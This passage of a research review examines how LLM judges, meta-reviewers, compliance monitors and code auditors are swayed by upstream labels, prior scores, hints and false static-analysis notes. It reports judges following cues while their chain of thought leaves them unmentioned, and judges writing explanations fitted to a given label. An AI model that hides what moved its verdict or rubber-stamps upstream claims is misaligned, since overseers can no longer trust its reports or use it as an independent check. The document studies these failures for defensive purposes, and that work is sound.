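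With the warning, planted labels did not reduce accuracy, although the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6. On Llama's own errors, showing the label still raised agreement with the wrong label by 7.7 points, compared with 15.8 under the original prompt. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4.1 correct more of Llama's errors but made it less accurate on the other cases, and did not reliably protect it from the label's influence.

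The warning may have failed on grades but worked on labels because it stopped the judge from copying the earlier verdict without making it less strict. A prior score gives the judge a value to copy, while a revision notice and an attempt number also suggest that the answer has already failed once, which might make a judge stricter in general. This would fit the summary, where the size of the prior score stopped mattering but the grade still fell. In the compliance task, the judge chose among three categories, so it could not mark a case down slightly, and the revision notice alone had no effect. This explanation is untested. The label may also have still influenced the judge slightly, but rarely enough to change a category. The grading result comes from one answer to one task, so the contrast may not hold on others.

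### What a correct label would have added

Every label in the compliance experiment was wrong, and every prior score in the grading experiment was random and below the pass mark. The experiments therefore measure the harm from bad upstream verdicts but not the benefit of good ones. Llama's labels would have been right for 219 of the 441 cases in real use, but GPT-4.1 received no correct labels in the compliance experiment.

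In the published figures, GPT-4.1 without labels was right on 48 of Llama's 222 errors and 167 of the 219 cases Llama got right. Its total of 215 was slightly below Llama's 219, so the larger model was no more accurate than the classifier it was meant to check. When it saw Llama's wrong labels, it was right on only 25 of the 222 errors. To reach 215 again, it would have to be right on 190 of the other 219 cases when it saw their correct labels, 23 more than it got right without labels.

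GPT-4.1 got 52 of these cases wrong without a label, so correct labels would have to fix 44% of them. Llama's wrong labels give a rough idea of whether that is plausible. GPT-4.1 disagreed with 76 of those labels when it couldn't see them, and showing them produced a net 35 more agreements, or 46% of the 76. If correct labels were equally persuasive, showing Llama's real labels would have left overall accuracy about the same. That would still be a poor result for a second stage, because the operator would be paying for a larger model and getting the smaller one's accuracy. The sample may also not resemble ordinary traffic, since none of the cases that Llama labelled correctly was compliant.

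The grading experiment is similarly limited because a genuine earlier score usually contains some information, even if it was given to an earlier draft. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research on human raters in which seeing earlier scores helped when individual ratings were noisy.

The full prompt also added an attempt number and changed the layout, so the score was not the only difference. A control with the same layout and an irrelevant number would have separated these effects. This problem does not affect the measured influence of each extra point on the summary, because only the prior score changed between those runs.

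### Anchoring on numbers

In most earlier work on anchoring, language models estimated quantities. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three OpenAI models 62 forecasting questions from a prediction game. For one question, the models had to predict the temperature in Ottawa on a coming Sunday. The prompt included the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and a prediction presented as coming from the game, either 60°F from "Tom" or 76°F from "Sally".

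Predictions like these moved the models' answers more consistently than plain facts, such as a share's highest and lowest price the week before. On one question with predictions 16 units apart, GPT-4's average answers differed by 12.7. The difference was 15.0 when GPT-4 was told to reason step by step and 13.9 when it was told to ignore the prediction. Across the questions, a typical gap between GPT-4's answers was about 45% of the gap between the hints, compared with 61% for people in an earlier study. Deferring to the predictions may have been reasonable, because someone else's forecast is evidence about an uncertain future, but it is harder to justify when GPT-4 had been told to ignore them.

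When shown both predictions, GPT-4 returned to roughly its unaided answer on eight of the 12 questions that had them. On those eight, one prediction was above the unaided answer and the other was below. On the other four, GPT-4's answer stayed well away from its unaided one. So a second upstream score would correct the first only if the two happened to err in opposite directions.

Irrelevant numbers give a purer test of anchoring. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) told models, for example, that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then asked how much a pelican weighs. In a separate test, they asked whether a quantity was higher or lower than a given value before asking for an estimate. They counted a question as anchored if the shift was statistically significant and above a set size. Across both tests, the share of anchored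 questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode to about 61% for a model with half a billion parameters. Irrelevant numbers anchored Qwen3-235B on only 5% of questions.

Llama 3.1 8B was barely affected in the grading experiment but was anchored on 35% of these questions, so a model that passes one anchoring test may fail another.

Huang and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Llama 3.1 8B. They disturbed the model's processing of a prompt and then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought back the original answer. The states linked to the anchor mattered only in the first half of the model's 32 layers. The test covered ten questions, so it is only a first indication of where the effect arises.

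Most remedies did little. Telling Llama to think carefully left the share of anchored questions at 37%, and supplying background knowledge raised it to 51%. Having the model set its own standard for the answer before giving one worked best, lowering the share to 25%. The same method did not help Qwen2.5 7B overall and made it more susceptible to irrelevant numbers. Models trained to reason had the lowest rates of anchoring, but one of them, DeepSeek-R1, still lowered its grades by 0.269 in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues. Reasoning may help a model resist an obviously irrelevant number but not one that looks like a colleague's judgment.

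### A judge's own earlier verdicts

A judge's own previous verdicts can also influence it if an engineer runs many items through one conversation to save tokens. In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), 12 models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with answers already filled in. The filled-in answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Each model judged each item ten times in each condition, and its majority verdict after earlier questions differed from its majority verdict in a fresh conversation in 15.3% of comparisons.

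Five earlier answers had about as much effect as 50. This is hard to explain as the model sensibly estimating how many items in the batch are bad, because 50 answers contain much more information about that than five. The effect was largest on items where the model's answers already varied between runs, much as the radiologists deferred most when their own evidence was weak. Verdicts on code changed most often, whereas code review was the least affected category in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues.

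The direction of the effect is unclear. Temkit concludes that earlier answers pull the verdict towards those answers, and that any history, even a balanced one, pushes models towards "no". But under the paper's own formula, its negative scores after mostly "no" answers mean that the models said "no" less often. In a follow-up on code review, both kinds of history made GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B more likely to say "yes". The results show that a shared conversation can change verdicts, but they don't show that judges copy their own past answers. Temkit's main recommendation, a fresh conversation for each item, is sensible either way. Hiding upstream verdicts from a judge does not make its own verdicts independent of each other if it reviews a whole batch in one conversation.

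### AI meta-reviewers

Scientific conferences often have a meta-reviewer, who reads the other reviewers' reports on a paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it. The meta-reviewer is expected to use the reviewers' verdicts, so the question is how much weight they get.

In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o act as meta-reviewer for 508 papers that a conference had accepted. Changing a positive recommendation to "strong reject" lowered GPT-4o's score out of 10 by 1.65 when they asked for only an overall score, by 0.58 when they asked it to add brief justifications, and by 0.01 when they also asked it to score each aspect of the paper separately.

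A fall of 1.65 may not be excessive, since the plain average would fall by 1.75 if one of four reviewers changed a score from 8 to 1. The fall of 0.01 is not clearly a success, because with that format the score hardly moved whatever Li and colleagues altered. Removing key methods from the paper itself should have lowered the score, but it raised it by 0.09. GPT-4o may have been responding to very little, like the Bitcoin judge that never flagged anything.

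*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compares panels of up to eight AI reviewers with the recorded human judgments on 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. A panel of eight scored papers only about as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. The models' scores moved together through rebuttal, discussion and the final decision, but the shared errors remained. The paper also tests six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discourage conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

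Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a case from this research. Nine AI adjudicators read AI-written reviews of a paper that a conference had rejected, and all nine recommended accepting it. When they received the original human reviews instead, a majority rejected it. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when given AI reviews and 5.8% when given human ones.

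This resembles a label-flip test, but reviews also contain arguments and evidence, so some changes may have been justified. The comparison favours the human reviews, because the conference had them when it made the decisions used as the answer key.

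## Explanations written to fit a given label

A label-flip test counts changed verdicts, so it misses a reviewer that keeps its verdict but changes its reasons. Suppose an LLM judge allows a borderline post whether or not it sees a flag. It calls the post a joke between friends when there is no flag, but hostile and just short of breaking the rule when there is one. The flip rate is zero, but a moderator who reads the second explanation will think worse of the post.

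The output format can encourage explanations written to fit a label. A language model generates each word based on the words before it. If the format puts the verdict first and the model has no separate space to reason, the explanation can't have contributed to the verdict. An upstream verdict in the prompt can encourage such explanations even more, because the model then has a conclusion before it writes anything.

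### One comparison under five conditions

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested whether labels change an LLM judge's verdicts, its explanations or both. The judge compared two summaries of a document and could choose either one or call a tie. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92.

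Each judge saw the pairs under five conditions:

- no labels
- "true" labels, which attributed Summary 1 to an LLM and Summary 2 to a traditional program
- flipped labels, which swapped these attributions
- placebo badges, which looked credible but carried no information
- flipped labels, followed after the verdict by a correction

Each label here gives a summary's source, which is only a hint about its quality, not an upstream verdict. The "true" labels were also only half correct for these pairs, because an LLM had written both summaries.

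The five judges were small open models. With a plain prompt they never called a tie, although the prompt allowed it. The table shows how often they chose Summary 1 out of 1,000 comparisons, and how often they changed their verdict after the correction:

| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Flipped labels | Placebo badges | Changed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% | 85% |
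| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% | 78% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% | 83% |
| **Zephyr 7B** | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 82% |

Without labels, the judges split almost evenly, as they should on equivalent texts. Adding any kind of label produced large shifts. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but sampling error on 1,000 comparisons is about three percentage points, far too small to explain most of these shifts.

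It is much less clear that the judges followed what the labels said. The paper measures *outcome anchoring* as a share of the movement away from the unlabelled verdicts:

*anchoring = movement towards the favoured summary / all movement (towards either summary or a tie)*

The anchoring measure counts only increases in how often judges choose the summary labelled as an LLM's work. The plain judges scored 1.00 under "true" labels and about 0 under flipped ones. A judge that followed the labels would have scored high in both conditions, because flipping them should have moved its choice to Summary 2. Instead, all five judges chose Summary 1 more often under flipped labels than without labels. One possible cause is a preference for the first position that appears whenever labels are present, although the team reports randomizing the order of the summaries.

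The judges may instead have always preferred whichever summary was labeled "LLM", in which case the flipped-label counts would reflect the label rather than the text. The paper's main text calls anchoring under flipped labels negligible, but its appendix describes the same counts as strong anchoring.

The correction test fits a preference for the "LLM" label better than a preference for Summary 1. Mistral changed its verdict after 76% of corrections. If it had been choosing Summary 1 every time under flipped labels, most corrections would have moved it away from the summary it always chose when it saw the "true" labels from the start. A preference for the word "LLM" would explain the changes, because the correction moved that word to the other summary. But there was no control in which the judge was just asked to answer again, so some of the changes may have come from being challenged.

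The anchoring measure also doesn't reflect the size of the shift. When Qwen had to record its evidence first, "true" labels raised its choices of the favoured summary from 58 to 68 out of 1,000 and of the other summary from 57 to 60, for an anchoring of 10/13, or 0.77. With the plain prompt, its choices of the favoured summary rose from 460 to 750, for an anchoring of 1.00. The two scores look fairly close, although choices of the favoured summary rose by 10 with the first procedure and by 290 with the plain prompt.

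### When only the explanation changes

To isolate the explanations, Tapwal and colleagues looked at comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They converted each explanation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured *explanation drift* by how far apart the two embeddings were:

*drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2*

Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The paper reports drift of 0.75 to 0.81 and presents it as evidence of substantial rewriting.

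Under the paper's formula, a drift of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5. Such a negative similarity is implausible because two explanations of the same verdict on the same pair of summaries share most of their subject matter. The team may have used a different scale from the one it printed. If drift was 1 minus the cosine similarity, the similarities would be about 0.2, which is low but possible.

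The drift was also high under every kind of label, including the placebo badges. Small changes to a prompt often change a model's wording, so a fair baseline would be how much the explanation changes after adding irrelevant text to the prompt.

Another measure gives an explanation a score of 1 if its embedding is closer to a description of the favoured label, 0 if it is closer to a description of the opposite label, and 0.5 if it is equally close to both. Mistral had the highest average, at about 0.43, followed by Llama at 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three judges scored between 0 and 0.10. All are below 0.5, so the explanations were more often closer to the opposite label. That might only reflect how the team worded the descriptions. Scores for explanations written without labels would show whether it did. As published, these two measures don't establish that the judges rewrote their reasons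 to suit the label.

An experiment with padded summaries gives clearer evidence. The team added redundant text to one summary and checked whether the explanations praised it, for example by calling the repetition "detail". With the plain prompt, 30% to 55% of explanations did so, while only 4% to 11% of verdicts moved towards the padded summary.

### Recording the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues propose a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports each note with a quotation. It then scores the summaries using only these notes, which it can no longer edit, and the scores determine the verdict.

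With this procedure, the judges changed their verdict after 5% to 22% of corrections, compared with 76% to 85% for the plain prompt. They called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties, which agrees well with the human check, and adding labels hardly changed that share.

A judge that called every pair a tie would do even better on these tests. The experiment has almost no pairs in which one summary is clearly better, so it can't show whether the procedure still finds real differences. But willingness to call a tie doesn't explain the whole result. The team also tried a prompt that asked for an assessment on the same four criteria without fixed notes. With that prompt, Gemma called 840 of 1,000 unlabelled pairs ties, but only 215 once it saw the "true" labels. With fixed notes, its ties fell only from 937 to 925.

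The printed prompt still shows the labels while the judge takes its notes, so the procedure is not blind review. A label could influence which passages the judge quotes, and locking the notes would preserve that influence. The FBI's stricter rule after the Mayfield case requires examiners to record their analysis of a crime-scene print before they see a suspect's. An engineer could do the same here by removing the labels from the note-taking step and showing them, if at all, only after the judge has given its scores.

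### Reports on a decision already made

An explanation can also come from a component that had no part in the decision. *OCR-APT* (2025) describes a system that looks for long-running intrusions in computer audit logs. A graph neural network flags suspicious groups of events, and a language model then reconstructs the attack and writes a report for a security analyst. The system's average F1 for detection is 0.96, but this doesn't measure how well the language model can tell an attack from normal activity.

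Chaughule and colleagues tested this by giving the language model 26 groups of events, 8 malicious and 18 benign. The graph network would not have flagged some of the benign groups. The model wrote an attack report for all 26. The prompt had described its input as an anomaly alert, so the team removed that wording and asked directly whether each group was malicious or benign, but the model still called all 26 malicious.

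In normal use, then, the graph network's selection determines the verdict, and the report only adds an explanation. An analyst could not tell from the text that a report described a false alarm, because the model writes the same kind of report either way. The audit used a local Llama 8B model instead of the models in the original paper, so a stronger model might reject some of the benign groups.

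*RiskTagger* (2025) describes a system that labels cryptocurrency addresses involved in money laundering and produces a report for auditors. A language model grades how suspicious each address is, but the released code gives the same positive label to any level of suspicion, weak or strong. If the model finds no suspicion, the code drops the address without a label.

Chaughule and colleagues ran this system on 20 addresses linked to the theft from the Bybit exchange and 20 presumed innocent. Adding high-risk tags to the input changed the model's grade for 21 of the 40 addresses, but rerunning identical inputs also changed 21 grades, so the test found no effect of the tags beyond noise. The final label changed for at most one address in each group of 20. The model has some influence because it can remove an address by finding no suspicion, but the grade that a report explains does not affect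 the label.

### Genuine quotations that don't apply

Pipelines often require citations so that people can check an explanation. The Bitcoin monitor's text-matching check catches invented quotations but doesn't test whether real ones are relevant.

To test whether the clauses affected the verdict, Chaughule and colleagues hid the risk score and replaced the clauses in each of their written laundering cases with clauses about a different kind of laundering. Llama 8B, with the monitor's own prompt, still flagged 90% of the violating cases, compared with 100% when the clauses applied. Llama 70B flagged 97% to 100%. Only Qwen 14B with the neutral prompt flagged far fewer, falling from 99% to 41%.

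Flagging these cases is not absurd, since the conduct was still suspicious and a model may know that from its training. The fault lies in the stated reason. Many flags quoted an inapplicable clause word for word as their basis:

| Judge | Flags with inapplicable clauses | Flags quoting one as the basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B** | 123 | 50 (41%) |
| **Llama 70B** | 138 | 103 (75%) |
| **Qwen 14B** | 98 | 87 (89%) |

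All of these quotations passed the monitor's check. The larger Llama model quoted irrelevant clauses more often than the smaller one, so its explanations would look better documented without being better supported.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a related test on seven open models. They kept the facts of a legal case fixed and changed the legal authority the models had to apply. For example, they asked whether the facts violated the right to private life and, in another run, whether the same facts violated the ban on torture. The models were told to name the authority, and named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers. On human-rights and US Supreme Court cases, the verdict changed with the authority only 30% to 77% of the time.

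The verdict shouldn't always change, because the correct answer can be the same under both authorities. The fairest figures come from 12 confidentiality-agreement cases in which the correct answers differed. The models changed their verdict in only 50% to 67% of these cases, so at least one verdict was wrong in each of the others. Some of these errors may come from limited legal ability rather than from ignoring the clause, but either way, naming the correct clause was weak evidence that the model had applied it.

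### Does stated reasoning reveal what moved the answer?

Many models write out a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning before the final answer. If an upstream label changed a verdict, a reader might hope to see the label mentioned there. Researchers usually test for such mentions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces these tests to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that suggested answers and similar cues influenced models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young extended their test to 12 open-weight models, whose rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also depends on how answers are classified, since three methods applied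 to the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Where a reader looks makes a large difference. A companion paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compares the models' reasoning with their final answers in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| **Reasoning and answer** | 32.4% |
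| **Reasoning only** | 55.4% |
| **Answer only** | 0.5% |
| **Neither** | 11.8% |

A pipeline that stores only the final justification would therefore lose most of the mentions. The study counted keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons, especially in long reasoning. It also counted every answer that matched the hint as influenced, although a model might have made some of those mistakes without the hint.

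An upstream verdict usually arrives through a tool or a data record, where models seem less likely to acknowledge it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by placing the same text about a user's preferences, such as political views, in either the user's message or a tool's output. When their answers followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to state that they had tailored the answer if the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

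Telling the models to name their sources did not reliably help. How often models followed a preference without saying so depended on whether it came from a user message or a tool. The instruction narrowed this gap for only seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about information from the user. Because the cues were preferences rather than verdicts, a classifier's label might produce a different gap.

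Mentioning a cue is also different from resisting it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant facts, stray numbers or wrong answers to 500 arithmetic problems. These additions turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 1.3% of trials for GPT-4o and 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. Yet GPT-4o flagged the added material in only 13% of its responses, compared with 75% for Claude. Someone who judged independence by these remarks would conclude that Claude was much harder to mislead, when the two models were almost equally robust. Claude had also flagged the material in 10 of the 18 answers that the additions spoiled.

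Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating an explanation as false because it doesn't mention a hint. Any short account leaves out some causes, and the steps it includes may still have affected the answer. When they replaced reasoning that never mentioned the hint with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had some effect. They also sampled 16 responses per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model, Gemma 3 4B, mentioned it at least once for close to 90% of questions.

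The objection is sound, but it does little to reduce the concern about review pipelines. When the hint was in metadata, where upstream labels often appear, extra samples hardly increased the chance that it was mentioned. An analyst also normally reads only one explanation. If that explanation omits the label that changed the verdict, the omission matters even if the rest is accurate.

### What an explanation can prove

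*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes the ability to write a plausible rationale for a decision from the ability to identify what produced it. It covers models that explain human choices, but the distinction also applies to a reviewer that explains its own verdict or another component's.

Readers can check the claims in an explanation. If it cites a payment that doesn't appear in the records, that reason is wrong no matter which component made the decision. An explicit statement that the judge relied on the risk score is also useful evidence of deference. But the judge may have followed the score without mentioning it, and even a completely accurate explanation can't show whether the verdict would have been the same without the score. It also can't show that the judge's verdict determined the outcome, which in the Bitcoin monitor usually depended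 on the wallet rule.

Adding another LLM to grade the explanations doesn't solve this if it only checks whether they sound right. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three LLM judges on explanations of why a system had denied a request. The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for the correctness of their reasons. These ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones (AUC of 0.54 to 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5).

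A more specific question worked much better. One of the judges, Luna, was asked whether the request would be allowed if exactly the facts named in the explanation were changed, and it distinguished the explanations for which this was true with an AUC of 0.96. Engineers who can rerun the system don't need a judge for this, because they can change those facts and see whether the decision changes.

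## Code auditors given true and false static-analysis notes

Changing one fact and rerunning the case works especially well with code, because an experimenter can check any claim about a function against its text. Liu and Gao gave LLMs notes from a static analyser and had them audit functions for security flaws. Some of the notes were true, some falsely reassuring and some falsely alarming. The study included 16,572 audits by eleven model configurations from four vendors.

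A static analyser checks code without running it. For example, it might find each place where a program uses a number to pick a slot in an array, and look for an earlier line that keeps the number in range. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) points out that analysers flag harmless code because they match patterns regardless of what a program is for, and that they miss most flaws in logic or login checks. In one set of working LLM-written programs, about half of those flagged were secure. In another, two analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs. A reviewer therefore has good reason to doubt an analyser's result whether or not it flags the code.

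### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Liu and Gao took their functions from PrimeVul, a dataset that Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. PrimeVul includes pairs of functions from real projects, one from before a security fix and one from after. The two versions are often nearly identical, so a model can't tell them apart by recognising the project or the programming style. A model that calls everything vulnerable gets exactly one of each pair right.

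Many earlier datasets labelled every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable, although programmers often tidy up other code in the same change. When Ding and colleagues checked samples of 50 functions by hand, only a quarter of the "vulnerable" labels in one widely used dataset were correct. PrimeVul labels a function vulnerable if it was the only one the fix changed, or if experts' notes in a public vulnerability database point to it. These labels, which serve as the answer key, were correct in 86% of the sample for the first method and 92% for the second.

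The main set for Liu and Gao's study had 187 pairs. Their own analyser listed the risky operations in each function, with the checks that protect each one and anything the function fails to guarantee. From these lists they made six versions of the notes:

| Notes shown | Content | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Only the code | 374 |
| **All true** | Everything the analyser found | 374 |
| **Relevant and true** | Only operations near the fix | 189 |
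| **Irrelevant and true** | Only concerns about other operations | 183 |
| **False assurance** | On a vulnerable function, an invented guarantee that the missing check exists | 83 |
| **False alarm** | On a patched function, a false warning that a check is missing or gives no protection | 97 |

One pair comes from the multimedia project gpac. The vulnerable version rejects values of a number called *pps_id* that are too high, but not negative ones. The true notes list the missing lower limit as a concern. The false assurance replaces that concern with this guarantee:

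> pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)

Line 12 of the function is "return -1;", which checks nothing. A model can refute the note by reading the line it cites.

Any note about *pps_id*, true or false, draws the auditor's attention to the operation that matters. Comparing a false note with no note would combine that effect with the effect of the note being false, so Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations in the same function. Their comparison doesn't give a harmful flip rate, because that rate is measured against the verdict without notes.

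### False assurances did more damage than false alarms

Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to +7). Limiting the notes to relevant operations raised the accuracy of one model, deepseek-chat, by 6 points. Neither gain was statistically significant. In preliminary tests, the models' mistakes had mostly come from overlooking facts or weighing them poorly, and rarely from misreading the code. Giving the models a list of correct facts did little to prevent the more common mistakes.

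The false notes had these effects on the first four configurations:

| Model | Vulnerable functions caught: true notes → false assurance | Patched functions cleared: true notes → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **deepseek-chat** | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| **deepseek-flash, with reasoning** | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| **deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning** | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| **qwen-plus** | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

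With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught one that it had missed. Detection fell further for deepseek-v4-pro, but that test used 29 functions and the drop is not statistically significant. Liu and Gao later ran seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7 Flash and 13 for Qwen3.7 Max.

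False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they significantly raised it for deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash. The models' written answers suggest why. After an alarm, a model typically went to the flagged line, found the supposedly missing check, and concluded that the warning was false. Models cleared the function more often after finding the check themselves than when the notes had simply listed it. After an assurance, they more often repeated the guarantee as fact and moved on.

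Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. Among the first four models, only qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms (45% versus 36%). It was also one of the two models that false assurances did not mislead on these functions.

### Could the models have caught the false assurances?

Liu and Gao tested whether false assurances might be harder to refute than false alarms, since a model can refute an alarm by finding one check in the code but has to establish that no such check exists to refute an assurance. They gave deepseek-chat the notes in a separate call and asked it only to verify each claim against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually refute an assurance when asked to verify it.

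The gap was wider when counted by whole function. Among 57 pairs, the model refuted every false claim about 48 of the patched functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones. Part of the asymmetry may therefore come from a difference in difficulty.

In the same test, the model was also suspicious of true alarms, wrongly refuting 45% of the true concerns but only 2% of the true assurances. A reviewer that doubts alarms in general will do well when the alarms are false, and the main experiment has no condition that compares a true alarm with a false one on the same vulnerable function.

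In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. When GPT-5.5 decided which warnings to dismiss, it dismissed 11 to 18 of the real bugs, depending on the method. Liu and Gao suggest that models already check the kind of claim that pipelines rely on when they ask a model to sort alarms. These results suggest that the checking is often not good enough.

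An earlier LLM filter and human reviewers had both missed one of the real bugs. An audio driver rejects any value above 16, then uses the value to limit how far it writes into an array with 16 slots. The value is a 64-bit number that can be negative, and the driver shortens it to 32 bits after the check. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the check and becomes 17, which lets the driver write past the end of the array. A note that mentioned the check would be true but could still mislead an auditor into thinking the code is safe.

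Li and colleagues let an analyser, rather than the LLM, decide whether a reported error can occur. The LLM writes a small program that sets up the suspect code for analysis, and the analyser considers every possible input to that program. Further checks look for signs that the LLM has left out dangerous inputs. With GPT-5.5, the system dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 real bugs. Methods that let the LLM decide had overall accuracy 2.0 to 5.5 points higher because they dismissed more of the false alarms, which outnumbered real bugs four to one.

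### Measuring which way the verdict moves

To compare the two kinds of false note, Liu and Gao defined a direction-aware measure of asymmetry:

*A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true note)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true note)]*

The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and shows how far false assurances move verdicts towards "safe". The second uses patched functions and shows how far false alarms move them towards "vulnerable". If a model follows both equally, *A* is 0. For deepseek-chat, treating every wrong answer as a wrong verdict:

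*A = (0.36 − 0.25) − (0.21 − 0.33) = 0.11 + 0.12 = 0.23*

Each bracket is the accuracy lost to one kind of false note, so *A* is the difference between two losses. The real figure differs slightly because a few answers contained no verdict. *A* doesn't show why the losses differ. A model that became 10 points more likely to answer "safe" after any false note would score 0.10 − (−0.10) = 0.20 without trusting assurances in particular. The evidence that models check alarms more than assurances comes from their written answers.

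The first four configurations averaged +0.13, but Liu and Gao defined the measure after seeing those results. They then wrote a prediction and an analysis plan before running seven more models. Those seven averaged +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24, and six of them had a positive score. False assurances moved these models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". Liu and Gao registered the plan internally and published it only after collecting the data, so outsiders cannot verify when they wrote it.

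The tests that showed this asymmetry used short C and C++ functions with invented notes, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. Brown and colleagues found the opposite pattern in judges that inspect the work of AI agents, so the asymmetry does not hold for language models in general.

### How a model that flags everything can look independent

Like the Bitcoin judge that never flagged anything, an auditor that always answers "vulnerable" has a flip rate of zero without using the evidence. Its *A* is also zero. Its results on the patched functions reveal the problem, because it gets all of them wrong.

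Kimi K2.6, the only one of the seven models without a positive score, came fairly close to this. With true notes, it called 79% of functions vulnerable and was right about only 22% of the patched ones. Neither kind of false note changed its verdicts.

The direction-aware measure reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a model that already flags 78% of patched functions can rise by at most 22 points. A model can also appear unaffected because of which functions were sampled. False assurances lowered qwen-plus's detection rate by one point on the first set of functions, but from 89% to 78% on a fresh set. In an analysis planned after seeing the data, Liu and Gao pooled all the sets on which each model had run and found that deepseek-chat and qwen-plus had each lost 8 points.

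### Eight attempts at a remedy

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of making deepseek-chat less trusting of assurances. The table gives the change in the share of vulnerable functions it caught when the notes contained false assurances:

| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note** | +11 |
| **Remove all assurances from the notes** | No effect |
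| **Print each cited line of code beside the note** | No effect |
| **Reword assurances as claims to verify** | +18, then +8 on new functions |
| **Check claims in a separate call and withhold refuted ones** | +6 |
| **Check claims in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts** | +13, then +12 on new functions |
| **Decide first, then reconsider with the notes** | +5 |
| **Decide first, then reconsider with checked notes** | +6 |

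When Liu and Gao changed the notes from "holds here" to "to verify: the tool reports", detection rose from 64% to 82%, which was highly significant even after correcting for the four remedies tried. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.30). They had chosen the best of several prompts on the same functions they used to measure it, which tends to favor lucky results. The false assurances had also done less harm on the new functions, so there was less to recover. After this failure, they developed the remaining remedies on one set of functions and tested only the best on another.

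The model did not use contradictions between a note and its cited line unless something prompted it to check, even though printing that line should have exposed many false notes. For the *pps_id* note, it would put "return -1;" right beside the supposed check. Removing every assurance didn't help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the relevant notes were true.

Deciding before seeing advice can reduce people's reliance on it when it is wrong, but this approach did little against false assurances here. The model audited the function without notes, then saw them and was told to keep its verdict unless a note it had confirmed in the code gave it a reason to change. This was the only remedy that made true notes useful, raising accuracy by 5 points when the model saw all of them. Because the model gives its final verdict after reading the notes, an engineer who wants a blind verdict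 can use the first one.

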